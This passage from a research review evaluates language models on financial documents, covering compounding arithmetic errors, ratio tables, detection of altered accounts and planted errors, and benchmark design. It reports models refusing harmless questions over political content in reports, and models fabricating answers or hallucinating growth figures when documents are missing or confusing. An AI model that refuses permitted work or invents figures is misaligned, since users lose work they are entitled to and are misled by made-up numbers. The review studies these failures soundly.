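The formula assumes that a model is equally reliable at every step and never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that needs no financial knowledge. They gave models a list of common words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99, then named one word at a time. The model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first word, but within 15 words it had made a mistake more than half the time.

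Reliability also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers the conversation contained, the more new mistakes the model made. Models trained to reason before answering didn't have this problem and could handle much longer sums. GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers at once with a success rate of at least 80%, which implies that each step was about 99.99% reliable. Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 numbers and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120.

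*LEAD* (2026) describes the same decline over long sequences of simple steps and attributes it mostly to mistakes in carrying out a plan rather than in making one.

Models seem to get financial calculations wrong for a different reason, because they fail after far fewer steps. The problems in *FinChain* take between two and four steps on average, depending on difficulty, and supply every figure the model needs. GPT-5 got 82.0% of the final answers right with a tolerance of 5%, which by the formula means it was only about 93% reliable per step. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 scored between 84% and 85%. Since models can add hundreds of numbers, most of these errors probably come from choosing what to calculate rather than from the arithmetic. Some also come from disagreements about convention, such as which number to subtract from the other.

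Studies that sort errors by cause reach similar conclusions. *FinanceReasoning* found that models used the wrong formula more often as problems got harder, whereas arithmetic errors were about as common on easy problems as on difficult ones. *XFinBench* (2025) examined 400 answers from OpenAI's o1 and found that the two main causes of error were wrong or incomplete formulas and rounding too early. In Gemini's working on Mohawk Commons, a rounding difference of less than $0.1 million in the mortgage changed the final answer. A calculator tool would prevent such rounding errors, but GPT-4.1 would still have arrived at $55.9 million with one.

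### Tables of ratios

Analysts often need several ratios for several periods at once. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?*, tested whether models can calculate them using FinIndices, a benchmark made from the full financial statements of 829 listed Chinese companies. Some questions ask for one figure, and others ask for a table averaging about eight values, which gets no credit unless every value is right. The models answered each question with and without being given the formulas.

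| Model | One figure, with formula | One figure, without | Table, with formulas | Table, without |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.6% | 64.9% | 70.7% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.5% | 65.8% | 65.6% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.3% | 60.9% | 66.9% | 34.2% |

Tong and colleagues argue that producing a table leaves a model with less capacity to reason. The scores are weak evidence for this. If Gemini got each value right 79.6% of the time and its errors were independent, it would complete about 17% of average-sized tables, but it completed 70.7%. Errors probably cluster, since a model that applies one formula incorrectly will get a whole row wrong. The single questions may also be harder, because some leave out a necessary report, so the only correct answer is that the information is insufficient.

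The paper supports its argument with examples in which a model calculates a ratio correctly when it is the only figure requested but wrongly when filling in a table. In one table, the model had to calculate how much a company's net assets had changed since the same quarter of the previous year. It used the balance from the start of the current year instead and answered −3.25%, when the right answer was −4.22%. But the ratio it calculated correctly on its own was for a different company, so the model may have made the error because the accounts used for the table were harder to read.

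The scoring would miss many errors like this because it checks whether each required number appears somewhere in the table, not whether it is in the right cell. A model that swapped the figures for two years would get full marks.

Tong and colleagues also take the lower scores when models aren't given formulas as proof that the models haven't memorised the standard ones. But some ratios have more than one accepted formula. Turnover days, for example, measure how long a company takes to sell its stock or collect its bills, and the answer key assumes a year of 360 days. A model that used 365 would get a slightly different number and fail the whole table. The drop in scores therefore reflects both gaps in the models' knowledge and reasonable choices that the key doesn't accept.

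A more serious problem is that the answer key doesn't match the question's formula in one of the paper's own worked examples. Chinese companies' interim reports give totals for the year to date, so expenses for the 12 months to June 2025 are those for the first half of 2025, plus all of 2024, minus the first half of 2024. The paper's figures for three kinds of expense at Dongtian Micro are correctly calculated this way, at 5.51 million yuan, 39.07 million and −5.39 million. The formula in the question adds them, which gives 39.18 million, but the key has 36.06 million, so a model that followed the instructions exactly would be marked wrong. The paper's only explanation for the difference is unspecified "netting adjustments".

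Experts checked the answers to only 640 of the 68,307 questions, and the scores in the table above come from those 640. On tables with formulas, Gemini scored 70.7% on the checked questions but 26.6% and 34.5% on two sets of unchecked ones. Mistakes in the unchecked answer keys could explain much of this gap, because one wrong value in a key is enough to fail a correct table.

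## How do models handle errors in the text they are given?

A model can copy and calculate perfectly and still give a wrong answer if its source document is wrong. Companies sometimes publish incorrect figures, and users sometimes attach the wrong file or a bad scan. Ideally, a model would detect the problem and report it to the user. In tests, models detect many errors but also report errors in documents that have none.

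### One altered figure

*FinVerBench*, by Silu Panda, tests whether models can tell sound accounts from faulty ones. Panda took the balance sheets, income statements and cash flow statements of 43 large US companies from the XBRL data in their 10-Ks. Panda then made faulty copies by changing one figure in each by between 0.5% and 20%, up or down at random. (A few changes are 25%.) The changes fall into four categories:

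| Category | What the change breaks | Example | Number in test |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Arithmetic | A sum within one statement | Inventory no longer fits the total for current assets | 16 |
| Cross-statement | A match between two statements | Net income differs between the income statement and the cash flow statement | 24 |
| Year-over-year | A link between one year and the next | Opening cash differs from the previous year's closing cash | 15 |
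| Magnitude | Any visible figure, to see whether the size of the change matters | Revenue is 0.5% too high | 7 |

The test has 105 sets of accounts, of which 43 are the originals and 62 are altered. Fourteen models completed it. Each model received one set at a time and had to decide whether it contained an error. The prompt included a checklist of relationships to verify and an instruction to ignore small rounding differences.

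### False alarms

Seven of the fourteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, reported an error in every set of accounts, altered or not. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek R1 each passed only two of the 43 unaltered sets. The false positive rate, the share of correct documents wrongly reported as containing an error, was therefore at least 95% for these nine models.

| System | Altered accounts flagged | Clean accounts flagged | Accuracy |
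|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Program with 15 fixed rules | 51.6% | 0% | 71.4% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% | 65.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% | 61.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 95.3% | 60.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.2, 5.4 and 5.5 | 100% | 100% | 59.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% | 59.0% |
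| Llama 4 Scout | 87.1% | 83.7% | 58.1% |

Accuracy makes these models look better than they are. Of the 105 sets of accounts, 62 were altered and 43 were clean, so a checker that flagged every set would score 59%. Gemma 3 27B behaved very differently, missing half the errors but passing most of the clean accounts, yet it scored only about three points higher.

False alarms matter even more in practice, because most published accounts are sound. Suppose 20 of 1,000 sets of accounts contain an error. At the rates in the table, Gemma would find 10 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 205 of the other 980, so fewer than one in twenty of its alarms would be right. Claude Sonnet 4 raised no false alarms, but the test included only 43 clean sets, so that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 8.2%, or about 80 false alarms in this example.

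The program with fixed rules was more accurate than every model except Claude Sonnet 4. It flagged no clean accounts, but this is weak evidence of reliability because Panda chose rules that hold exactly in those accounts. When Panda extended the program to 30 rules, it caught every error but also flagged every clean set of accounts, as the seven models did.

The rates for DeepSeek R1 and MiniMax M2.5 are less certain than the others. Panda specified a fixed format for answers, and when a response didn't follow it, a program inferred the verdict from keywords. This happened for 64 of DeepSeek R1's 108 responses and 73 of MiniMax's.

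### Omitted items mistaken for errors

GPT-4.1's answer about Cisco shows how these false alarms arise. The model correctly added Cisco's cash, the money its customers owed and its inventory, and got $18.2 billion. The accounts listed total current assets of $35.0 billion, so GPT-4.1 reported an error. It had treated those three items as all of Cisco's current assets. The other $16.8 billion was in items such as prepaid expenses, which the simplified accounts in *FinVerBench* leave out.

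Panda read GPT-4.1's explanations for its 41 false alarms and found that in 39 of them there was a real gap between the visible figures but no error in the accounts. The two clean sets that GPT-4.1 passed belonged to UPS and Berkshire Hathaway, whose visible items happened to add up approximately. A calculator wouldn't have prevented the 39 false alarms, because it would have confirmed the gap.

The prompt encourages this mistake. One item on its checklist is whether cash, money owed by customers and inventory add up to total current assets, and for Cisco they don't. Another is whether current assets plus property and equipment equal total assets, which is false for any company that owns other long-term assets. A junior accountant given this checklist might well have flagged Cisco too.

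Panda acknowledges the problem and doesn't present the results as a general ranking. Panda also wrote a second prompt warning that accounts may omit items, but didn't compare the models on it. Doing so would show how much of the false positive rate comes from the checklist. For now, the 95% to 100% rates apply only to these models with these instructions.

The checklist is probably only part of the explanation. The prompt also told the models to flag only genuine errors, and Claude Sonnet 4 passed all 43 clean sets with the same instructions. MiniMax M2.5 also flagged every clean set with two other prompts, one of which had no checklist, but Panda didn't try those prompts on any other model.

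Some of the alarms are also easier to defend than the one about Cisco. GPT-4.1 subtracted Amazon's tax from its income before tax, got $60.9 billion, and flagged the stated net income of $77.7 billion. Panda attributes the difference to income from partly owned companies and other items. Net income is usually close to pre-tax income minus tax, so a careful reader would want to know what explained a gap of nearly $17 billion. A useful response would say that something seems to be missing, but the models had to answer yes or no.

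### Errors that arithmetic can't reveal

Claude Sonnet 4 detected every altered set of accounts partly because of a flaw in the test. Raising $532 million by 0.5%, for example, gives $534.66 million, and the two decimal places stand out in accounts that otherwise use whole millions. Some of the model's explanations mentioned these decimals. When Panda rounded the altered figures to match the real ones, detection fell from 100% to 79% (49 of the 62 altered sets). The model still raised no false alarms.

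Panda also tried rounding with two other models. Qwen 3 235B's detection rate fell from 93.5% to 83.9%, while Llama 4 Maverick's stayed at 66.1%. Their false positive rates didn't change.

Even a perfect checker might not reach 100% on the rounded accounts, because *FinVerBench* counts an error as observable if the altered figure is visible, even if a reader has no way to tell that it's wrong. If Panda raised Cisco's inventory by 5%, for instance, the three visible items would still fall far short of the total, as they did before the change, so adding them up would not reveal the error.

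The program with 15 rules gives a rough idea of how common this is. It caught all 24 cross-statement errors, where the same figure appears twice, but only 8 of the other 38. If Claude Sonnet 4 caught the same 32 errors in the rounded accounts, it also found 17 of the remaining 30. It may have found some of those because they break relationships that the program doesn't check, or because a change of 20% looks implausible beside the previous year's figure. Panda also can't rule out that the model remembered the true figures from the public 10-Ks.

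The test also differs from fraud, because a person who inflates revenue will usually adjust other figures so that the accounts still add up. Checks like these are better suited to finding typing and tagging mistakes than deliberate deception.

### Errors in reports and contracts

Many errors in financial documents are in the text. To build a test called FinED-Bench, He and colleagues planted 4,123 such errors in 973 documents, mostly Chinese. The documents include research reports, contracts and prospectuses, all published after February 2025. The test leaves out balance sheets and income statements because checking those often requires the underlying records.

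The planted errors fall into three groups. A reader can spot general errors, such as a date of April 31, without financial knowledge. Financial knowledge errors include misused terms and references to the wrong law. Reasoning errors include contradictions between distant parts of a document and conflicting clauses. A model gets credit only if it quotes the faulty sentence and names the right type of error.

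GPT-4o had the highest overall F1 score of the models, at 48.3%, compared with 63.6% for people. F1 combines precision, the share of error reports that were correct, and recall, the share of planted errors that were found.

| Error group | GPT-4o precision | GPT-4o recall | Human precision | Human recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| General | 39.2% | 78.8% | 83.3% | 60.6% |
| Financial knowledge | 43.2% | 52.4% | 85.0% | 44.7% |
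| Reasoning | 28.4% | 57.4% | 84.6% | 44.0% |

In every group, GPT-4o found more of the planted errors than people did, but most of its error reports were false, compared with about one in six of people's reports. Panda's test showed a similar pattern, although low precision is not the same as a high false positive rate, which depends on how many correct documents a checker flags.

Some of GPT-4o's false reports would waste a reviewer's time. For example, it flagged "2025" as an impossible date in a sentence about a company's first-quarter report for that year, perhaps because its training data ended earlier. Others were partly right. When a document gave the amount of waste burned in square metres per day, GPT-4o flagged the problem but called it a format error instead of a unit error. It got no credit for this, although a human editor would still have found the warning useful.

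GPT-4o may also have had an advantage, because He and colleagues used it to write the planted errors and do the first round of checks on them. Five human experts then reviewed the results.

Scores were much lower on longer documents. The best F1 score was between 58% and 60% on two kinds of short research report, but 9.5% on bond prospectuses. Document type may explain part of the gap, since a prospectus differs from a research report in more than length.

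Qwen3-14B's F1 score rose from 27.2% to 43.2% when it was allowed to reason before answering. On general errors, its precision rose from 31.2% to 53.2% and its recall from 36.7% to 49.8%, so it found more errors and a smaller share of its reports were false. Extra training on similar planted errors raised its overall score to 53.9%. He et al. generated the training examples in much the same way as the test, so some of that gain may come from recognising how GPT-4o writes errors.

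He and colleagues published these results in July 2026, but they tested the GPT models in May 2025, and their strongest model was GPT-4o, from 2024. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well current models would do.

### Errors that companies really made

Planted errors may differ from the ones companies make. *FinAuditing* uses real errors in XBRL filings from 2020 to 2024, taken from automated warnings by the Data Quality Committee, a body that checks such filings against published rules. Most of these errors concern the tags and the relationships between them, so an investor reading the printed report might never see them. The benchmark has 1,102 questions in three tasks:

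| Task | What the model must do | Best result |
|---|---|---:|
| Wrong tags | List the tags in a filing that don't fit | 12.4% (DeepSeek-V3) |
| Wrong relationships | Say which of three errors affects a given pair of concepts | 91.8% (GPT-4o) |
| Wrong values | Give a figure as reported and as it should have been | 13.9% (Fin-o1-14B) |

The score for the first task is the share of questions where at least one of the model's first 20 answers was right. In one example, a filing uses the tag for cash and cash equivalents where the rules allow only cash. Models usually missed this mismatch, and in *FinTagging* they also often confused similar tags.

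GPT-4o scored 9.1% on finding wrong tags, about a tenth of its score on classifying wrong relationships. In the relationship task, the question states that there is an error, identifies the two concepts involved and gives three descriptions to choose from. In the tag task, the model has to find the error itself in an extract that averages about 34,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The gap suggests that classifying a known error is much easier than finding one, though the tasks also involve different kinds of error.

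The very low scores on wrong values are harder to interpret because the prompt told models to give two numbers with no explanation, and the researchers limited each answer to 512 tokens. This left little or no room for a model to show its working when it needed to add several figures. Fin-o1-14B, a financial model trained to reason, failed to give a valid answer 71% of the time. It was right on 13.9% of all questions, so about half of its valid answers (13.9 / 29) were correct.

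The same limit may explain why Qwen3-32B and Fin-o1-14B scored exactly zero on the other two tasks, even though a model could get some answers right by guessing. Allowing longer answers would be a simple test of this.

### Explaining an error and correcting it

After finding an error, a model has to explain and correct it. In *FinReasoning*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested these steps separately on long Chinese financial texts. They planted one to three errors in each of 1,800 texts, split equally among misused terms, wrong facts and faulty logic, and gave the texts to 19 models.

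Zhu and colleagues conclude that models can explain errors but struggle to correct them. They scored each explanation and correction by averaging two measures of similarity to a reference text and a rating from model judges. The table shows the results with and without the similarity measures.

| Error type | Explaining, average | Correcting, average | Explaining, judges only | Correcting, judges only |
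|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Terms | 61.1 | 40.9 | 49.9 | 50.4 |
| Facts | 63.9 | 54.3 | 57.7 | 58.5 |
| Logic | 62.5 | 38.1 | 62.8 | 62.2 |

The averages show a gap of 10 to 24 points, but the judges saw almost no difference. The gap therefore comes from the similarity measures, which penalise a valid correction that uses different words from the reference. The models may still be worse at correcting errors, but these scores are weak evidence of that.

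Locating the errors seems to have been harder. The average F1 score for picking out the faulty sentences was 20.6% for terms, 40.0% for facts and 21.5% for logic. Zhu and colleagues suggest that factual errors are easier to find because they conflict more visibly with the rest of the text, whereas a model may miss a misused term if it hasn't learned the term's precise meaning.

One of their examples shows both problems. An altered text said that a figure had fallen by about 50% in a year, when it had risen by about 50%. A model identified the sentence but replaced the figure with a note that it couldn't confirm the data, instead of restoring the rise. It also missed the other two planted errors and reported three that didn't exist.

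The judges' marks depend somewhat on how their instructions are worded. When Zhu and colleagues reworded the prompt without changing the criteria, individual marks for explaining or correcting errors moved by up to 4.4 points. The order of the models stayed similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.95, where 1 means an identical order. This is partly because the models' marks ranged from about 2 to over 90, so most models were too far apart to change places.

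Models with similar scores did swap ranks when the wording changed. On explaining misused terms, GLM-4.6 beat Qwen3-Max 67.9 to 62.2 under the original wording but lost 64.2 to 66.5 under the new one. Some of this change may be ordinary variation between runs. The judges, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were also among the models tested, and DeepSeek-V3 tended to favour DeepSeek's models.

A more basic problem is that the paper's two rankings for handling errors in text contradict each other. The main results put ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 first, with 67.2 points, but the statistical analysis puts Claude Sonnet 4.5 first, with a confidence interval of 57 to 60.

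Models may do better when they can check a statement against trusted data. In another part of the benchmark, they compared statements about companies with a database after the researchers altered values, units or words such as "increase". The 19 models averaged 79.8 on this task, compared with 44.8 for errors in long texts. The scores measure different things, but a higher score with a database makes sense because it can provide information missing from a single document.

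### Faulty questions and damaged documents

Users make mistakes too. Kamble, Russak and colleagues (2025), in *Expect the Unexpected*, introduced a test called FailSafeQA to see how well 24 models cope with them. It has 220 questions and writing tasks based on long extracts from 10-Ks. The researchers altered the questions in three ways:

- They added spelling mistakes, such as "news paper" for "newspaper".
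- They shortened questions to incomplete phrases like those people type into a search engine.
- They replaced financial vocabulary with everyday language.

The researchers also introduced three kinds of document error. In one version, a program deleted, replaced or inserted characters to imitate scanning errors, with a probability of at most 10% per character. In another, the document was missing, as if the upload had failed. In the third, the document had nothing to do with the question. The right response to a missing or irrelevant document is to decline to answer and explain why.

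A model judge rated each response from 1 to 6, and a rating of 4 or more counted as a pass. The researchers calculated two scores. Robustness, *R*, is the share of questions for which a model passed all five answerable versions: the original, the three altered questions and the one with scanning errors. Context grounding, *G*, is the share of cases with a missing or irrelevant document in which the model properly declined to answer.

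| Model | Original | Scanning errors | All five versions (*R*) | Declined, missing document | Declined, irrelevant document |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| o3-mini | 98% | 90% | 90% | 51% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 95% | 85% | 43% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95% | 92% | 85% | 68% | 89% |
| Palmyra-Fin | 96% | 89% | 83% | 66% | 95% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 94% | 88% | 80% | 22% | 51% |
| Phi-3-mini | 86% | 69% | 58% | 34% | 54% |

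Spelling mistakes had little effect, lowering no model's pass rate by more than 5 points. Incomplete questions lowered pass rates by up to 8 points, and everyday vocabulary by up to 9.

Some of the everyday versions differ in meaning from the originals. Kamble and colleagues treat "Why did the company make more money in 2017?" as equivalent to a question about why revenue increased, but many people would take "make more money" to mean higher profit. A model that explained a rise in profit would have interpreted the question reasonably but might still be marked wrong, so some of the measured drop may be due to the change in meaning.

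Scanning errors hurt performance most, especially in small models, but GPT-4o's pass rate didn't fall. This result doesn't show that GPT-4o can recover damaged figures. A reader can usually guess a word with one wrong letter, but can't tell from the number 87,000 alone that the 7 was once a 1. If each character has a 10% chance of damage, all five digits have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of surviving, compared with 90% if the chance of damage is 2%. GPT-4o probably did well because the damage was often lighter than the maximum and many answers don't depend on one exact figure.

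Models were much worse at declining to answer. The 2017 question doesn't name a company, so a model can't identify the company without the document. Yet o3-mini, the most robust model, failed to decline properly in 49% of cases with a missing document and 33% with an irrelevant one. These two rates average to the 41% of cases in which Kamble and colleagues report that it fabricated information.

Requests for longer text, such as a blog post, made this worse. Across both kinds of document failure, o3-mini declined 63% of the time when asked a question but 27% of the time when asked to write something. Kamble and colleagues suggest asking for the facts first and then for the blog post.

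They describe a trade-off between answering despite faults and declining when there is no basis for an answer, and combine the two scores into one:

Compliance = 1.25 × *R* × *G* / (0.25 × *G* + *R*).

The formula gives more weight to declining. For o3-mini, *R* is 0.90 and *G* is 0.59, which gives a score of 0.63. Palmyra-Fin scored highest, with 0.81, just ahead of Qwen2.5-32B with 0.80. If the formula weighted the two abilities equally, Qwen2.5-32B would tie with Palmyra-Fin or score slightly higher. Kamble and colleagues work for Writer, which makes Palmyra-Fin. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, belongs to the same family as Qwen2.5-32B, so it could also be biased.

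The published scores don't show a trade-off across the 24 models. *R* and *G* have a positive correlation of about 0.4, mostly because the weakest models did badly on both. Among the 17 models with robustness of at least 80%, the correlation is close to zero. Kamble and colleagues themselves write that the idea of a negative relationship needs further research.

Comparing versions of the same model gives mixed evidence of a trade-off between robustness and declining to answer. DeepSeek trained versions of other companies' models on reasoning produced by R1. Its version of Qwen2.5-32B was about as robust as Qwen's own (86% against 85%) but properly declined much less often (39% against 79%). Its version of Llama 3.3 70B did show a trade-off, as it was more robust than Meta's (89% against 82%) but declined less often (38% against 45%). Training a model to work towards an answer may make it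 less likely to stop without one.

All 24 models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may be better at noticing missing information. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models lost less than 5 points when Dai and colleagues removed a necessary fact from exam questions. But a gap in a short exam question may be easier to spot than the wrong 10-K. Ordinary software can detect a failed upload before the model receives the question, but recognising an irrelevant report requires reading it.

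## Have newer and larger models reduced the errors?

Newer models answer more questions about financial documents correctly than 2023 models did, and small recent models often beat large older ones. But some new models score below those they replaced, and a model that gets more answers right doesn't always invent fewer figures. Researchers also keep rewriting the tests, so a difference between old and new scores may come mostly from the changes to the tests.

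### FinanceBench and the 81% failure rate

In *FinanceBench*, Islam, Kannappan and colleagues (2023) compiled 10,231 questions about 40 US-listed companies, including one about Boeing's cost of goods sold in fiscal 2022. They tested four models on 150 of the questions and graded each answer by hand as correct, wrong or declined.

Their best-known result is that GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, gave a wrong answer or none to 81% of the questions when a retrieval system searched about 360 filings at once. That figure applies to only one of several set-ups. In the others, the model got no document, a search limited to the right filing, the whole filing (cut to roughly the first 100,000 tokens if it was too long), or just the pages with the answer.

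| What the model received | Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No document | GPT-4 Turbo | 9% | 3% | 88% |
| Search of all filings | GPT-4 Turbo | 19% | 13% | 68% |
| Search of all filings | Llama 2 | 19% | 70% | 11% |
| Search of the right filing | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 11% | 39% |
| Search of the right filing | Llama 2 | 41% | 54% | 5% |
| The whole filing | GPT-4 Turbo | 79% | 17% | 4% |
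| The whole filing | Claude 2 | 76% | 21% | 3% |
| The pages with the answer | GPT-4 Turbo | 85% | 15% | 0% |

(In the first row, the paper's count of 126 declined answers would be 84%, not 88%.)

When GPT-4 Turbo searched all the filings, it answered 19% of the questions correctly and 13% wrongly, and refused the other 68%. Llama 2 also answered 19% correctly with the same setup, but it got 70% wrong, which is much worse for a user who can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Giving GPT-4 Turbo the whole filing turned most of its refusals into correct answers, raising the correct share to 79%, but its wrong answers also rose to 17%.

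The 79% also depends on the order of the prompt. Islam and colleagues got it by putting the filing before the question. When they put the question first, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell to 25% and Claude 2's fell from 76% to 37%.

Later papers often quote only the result for the search of all filings. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) mentions the 81% but none of the results from better set-ups. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* gives 19% as the accuracy of the best model tested in FinanceBench. A reader who compares that 19% with a score from 2026 will greatly overestimate how much models have improved at reading, because the fair baseline for a model given the right document is about 80%.

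Researchers still use FinanceBench questions but now grade the answers differently. *Bad Genius* (2026) runs GPT-5.4 on the benchmark and uses GPT-5.6 Sol to check whether each answer matches the answer key. Changing the grader can matter more than changing the model. In *FinVerify* (2026), a model judge assessed 67 answers to FinanceBench questions and rejected 22 of the 45 that were correct.

### Twenty models on identical passages

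Model generations are easier to compare when every model gets the same questions and text. Jan Spörer of the University of St. Gallen tested models this way with Financial Touchstone, which has 2,967 questions about 495 annual reports from companies in 22 countries. The questions cover revenue, revenue growth, cash flows, key financial measures, business segments and legal form.

A retrieval system split each report into passages of 1,000 tokens and picked the five that best matched the question. All twenty models received the same five, so differences between their scores can't come from retrieval. For 575 questions, the passages didn't contain enough information for a full answer. Spörer left these questions out of the main scores to measure the models' reading separately from the system's retrieval.

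On the other 2,392 questions, Claude Opus 4.6, from 2026, scored highest at 88.4%, and GPT-4o, from 2024, scored lowest at 69.2%. Their error rates were therefore about 12% and 31%. Random variation can't explain this gap, since the margin of error for each score is less than 2 points.

Hallucinations did not fall in step with the other errors:

| | Correct | Hallucinated |
|---|---:|---:|
| Kimi K2.6 | 83.5% | 0.13% |
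| Mistral 3 | 81.3% | 13.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 80.9% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.6% | 0.08% |
| Grok 4 | 71.3% | 4.2% |
| Magistral | 70.1% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | 69.2% | 4.5% |
| People | 82.8% | 2.8% |

Spörer defines hallucination more narrowly than this report does, counting a figure that a model assigns to the wrong year or label as an error but not as a hallucination. By this definition, Gemini 2.5 Pro hallucinated in two of its 2,392 answers, while its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, hallucinated in about 40 (1.7%). The paper's appendix shows that "Gemini 3 Pro" was a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Grok 4.1 got many more answers right than Grok 4 but hallucinated slightly more often.

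Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked only thirteenth for accuracy. A model can keep its hallucination rate low by leaving out whatever the passages don't clearly support, but some of its answers will then be incomplete. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did well on both measures, ranking third for accuracy and hallucinating in about three answers.

Some Chinese models also refused harmless questions because of political content in the reports. All three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the state-owned company Kweichow Moutai, whose report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions when Spörer used Moonshot's own service, including six about Nintendo, but answered all 20 through a reseller. In the final data, only 18 of the 23,736 answers from Chinese models were refusals.

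### Do the best models beat people?

Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 all scored above the 82.8% that Spörer reports for people. However, the models' scores exclude the 575 questions on which retrieval failed. The people had to find the information in the reports themselves, and their score includes any failures to find it.

The paper contains enough information to put the 575 questions back. The two Claude models answered 12% to 13% of them correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 therefore got about

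(0.884 × 2,392 + 0.125 × 575) / 2,967 = 74%

of all the questions right, which is well below the human score.

That comparison is unfair to the model, which saw very little of each report. The reports average about 168,000 tokens, and the five passages it saw contain at most 5,000, or about 3%. A person could turn to other pages, while the model had only those passages. To compare them on the whole task, researchers would have to let the models search the report too.

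The human score also comes from an earlier version of the test. Spörer has since reworded all six questions, corrected 82 reference answers and tightened the instructions to the model judge. According to the University of St. Gallen's *New Benchmark shows* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91.6% on the earlier version, with a hallucination rate of 3.2%. On the new version, it scored 76.6%, with a hallucination rate of 0.08%. People might also have scored lower on the stricter version, but Spörer kept the old human score as the reference.

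But the annotators worked in better conditions than most analysts. They had several weeks, no time pressure and instructions to double-check every answer, so Spörer reasonably treats their score as a best case.

The choice of judge is another weakness. Claude Opus 4.6 graded sixteen of the twenty models, including itself, and it ranked first, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 second. Claude Opus 4.8 graded the other four. Spörer had independent judges regrade 100 answers, and they agreed with the original grades 89% to 94% of the time, which suggests the grades are broadly sound. But 100 answers over twenty models would be about five each, too few to show whether the judge favoured its own answers by a few points. Claude Opus 4.6 leads Kimi K2.6 by 4.9 points, so even a small bias could account for much of the lead.

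### Segments, fiscal years and crores

Three questions from Financial Touchstone show what newer models still get wrong, and one of them casts doubt on the answer key. (At the other extreme, all twenty models correctly gave Toyota's legal form.)

The first question asks for Unilever's business segments in 2021. The answer key lists five areas in which the company hoped to grow, including skin care and plant-based foods. The passages also contained Unilever's three official reporting segments: Beauty & Personal Care, Foods & Refreshment, and Home Care. Only GLM-4.7 and Qwen3-Max got credit. Spörer concludes that the models confused the two lists, but in accounting a segment is a division whose results a company reports separately. An accountant would probably have given the three official segments, so the answer key may have misused the term. GLM-4.7 and Qwen3-Max were also among the four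 models that Claude Opus 4.8 graded, so a more lenient judge may partly explain why they got credit.

The second question asks for the 2023 revenue growth of Bajaj Finance, an Indian lender. The source report spreads its figures over several tables with different fiscal-year conventions. Two models answered correctly, but six, including Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1, hallucinated plausible growth rates that the passages didn't support. These were some of the strongest models in the test, so models with better average accuracy can still invent figures when the layout is unfamiliar.

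The third question asks for the 2022 revenue of Tata Consultancy Services, which reports in crores. A crore is ten million, so Marlow's net sales of $150 million would appear as 15 crore. Twelve models answered correctly, including GLM 5, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2, but Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 did not. Spörer suggests that Chinese models may have seen more Asian financial documents in training. That's possible, but one question is weak evidence, and the crore is an Indian unit, not a Chinese one.

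### The newest models on Vals AI's Finance Agent

The strongest models in Financial Touchstone date from early 2026. For later models, the best evidence comes from Finance Agent, a test by the evaluation company Vals AI. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Nashold and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. Experts wrote 537 questions, mostly about documents published in 2024 or later, and a second expert checked each question. The models have to find the documents themselves, using tools that include a search of SEC filings.

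The Decoder reported that OpenAI's o3 led the first version with 48.3%. Vals AI has replaced the test three times since then:

| Version | Date of results | Leading model | Score |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 1 | 2025 | o3 | 48.3% |
| 1.1 | May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.4% |
| 2 | October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 65.4% |
| 2.1 | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.5% |

The scores in this table depend on the version of the test as well as the model, so they shouldn't be read as a record of progress. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.4% on Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* but 51.5% on version 2, which has harder questions and stricter grading. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.6% on version 2 and 67.9% on version 2.1.

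Comparisons within one version of a benchmark are more useful, and Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* has results for 81 models. Each model attempts the 450 test questions three times. Three models from rival companies grade each answer against a list of points. An answer scores zero if it gets an essential fact or figure wrong, and otherwise earns partial credit for the points it covers.

One question asks whether the health insurer Centene had to pay its customers a rebate in 2020 or 2025. Insurers owe a rebate if they spend less than 80% or 85% of premiums on medical care, depending on the type of plan. A model whose answer passed every check divided Centene's 2020 medical costs of $86.3 billion by premium revenue of $100.1 billion and got 86.2%, which is above both minimums. Dividing by "premium and service revenues" of $103.8 billion would have given 83.1%, which is below the 85% minimum.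 The model used the right denominator by following Centene's own definition of the ratio.

Most families of models improved over successive releases, but OpenAI's did not:

| Family | Scores on version 2, oldest model first |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 4.5: 31.0%; 5.5: 54.1% |
| Claude Opus | 4.7: 51.5%; 4.8: 53.9%; 5: 58.6%; 5.5: 58.6% |
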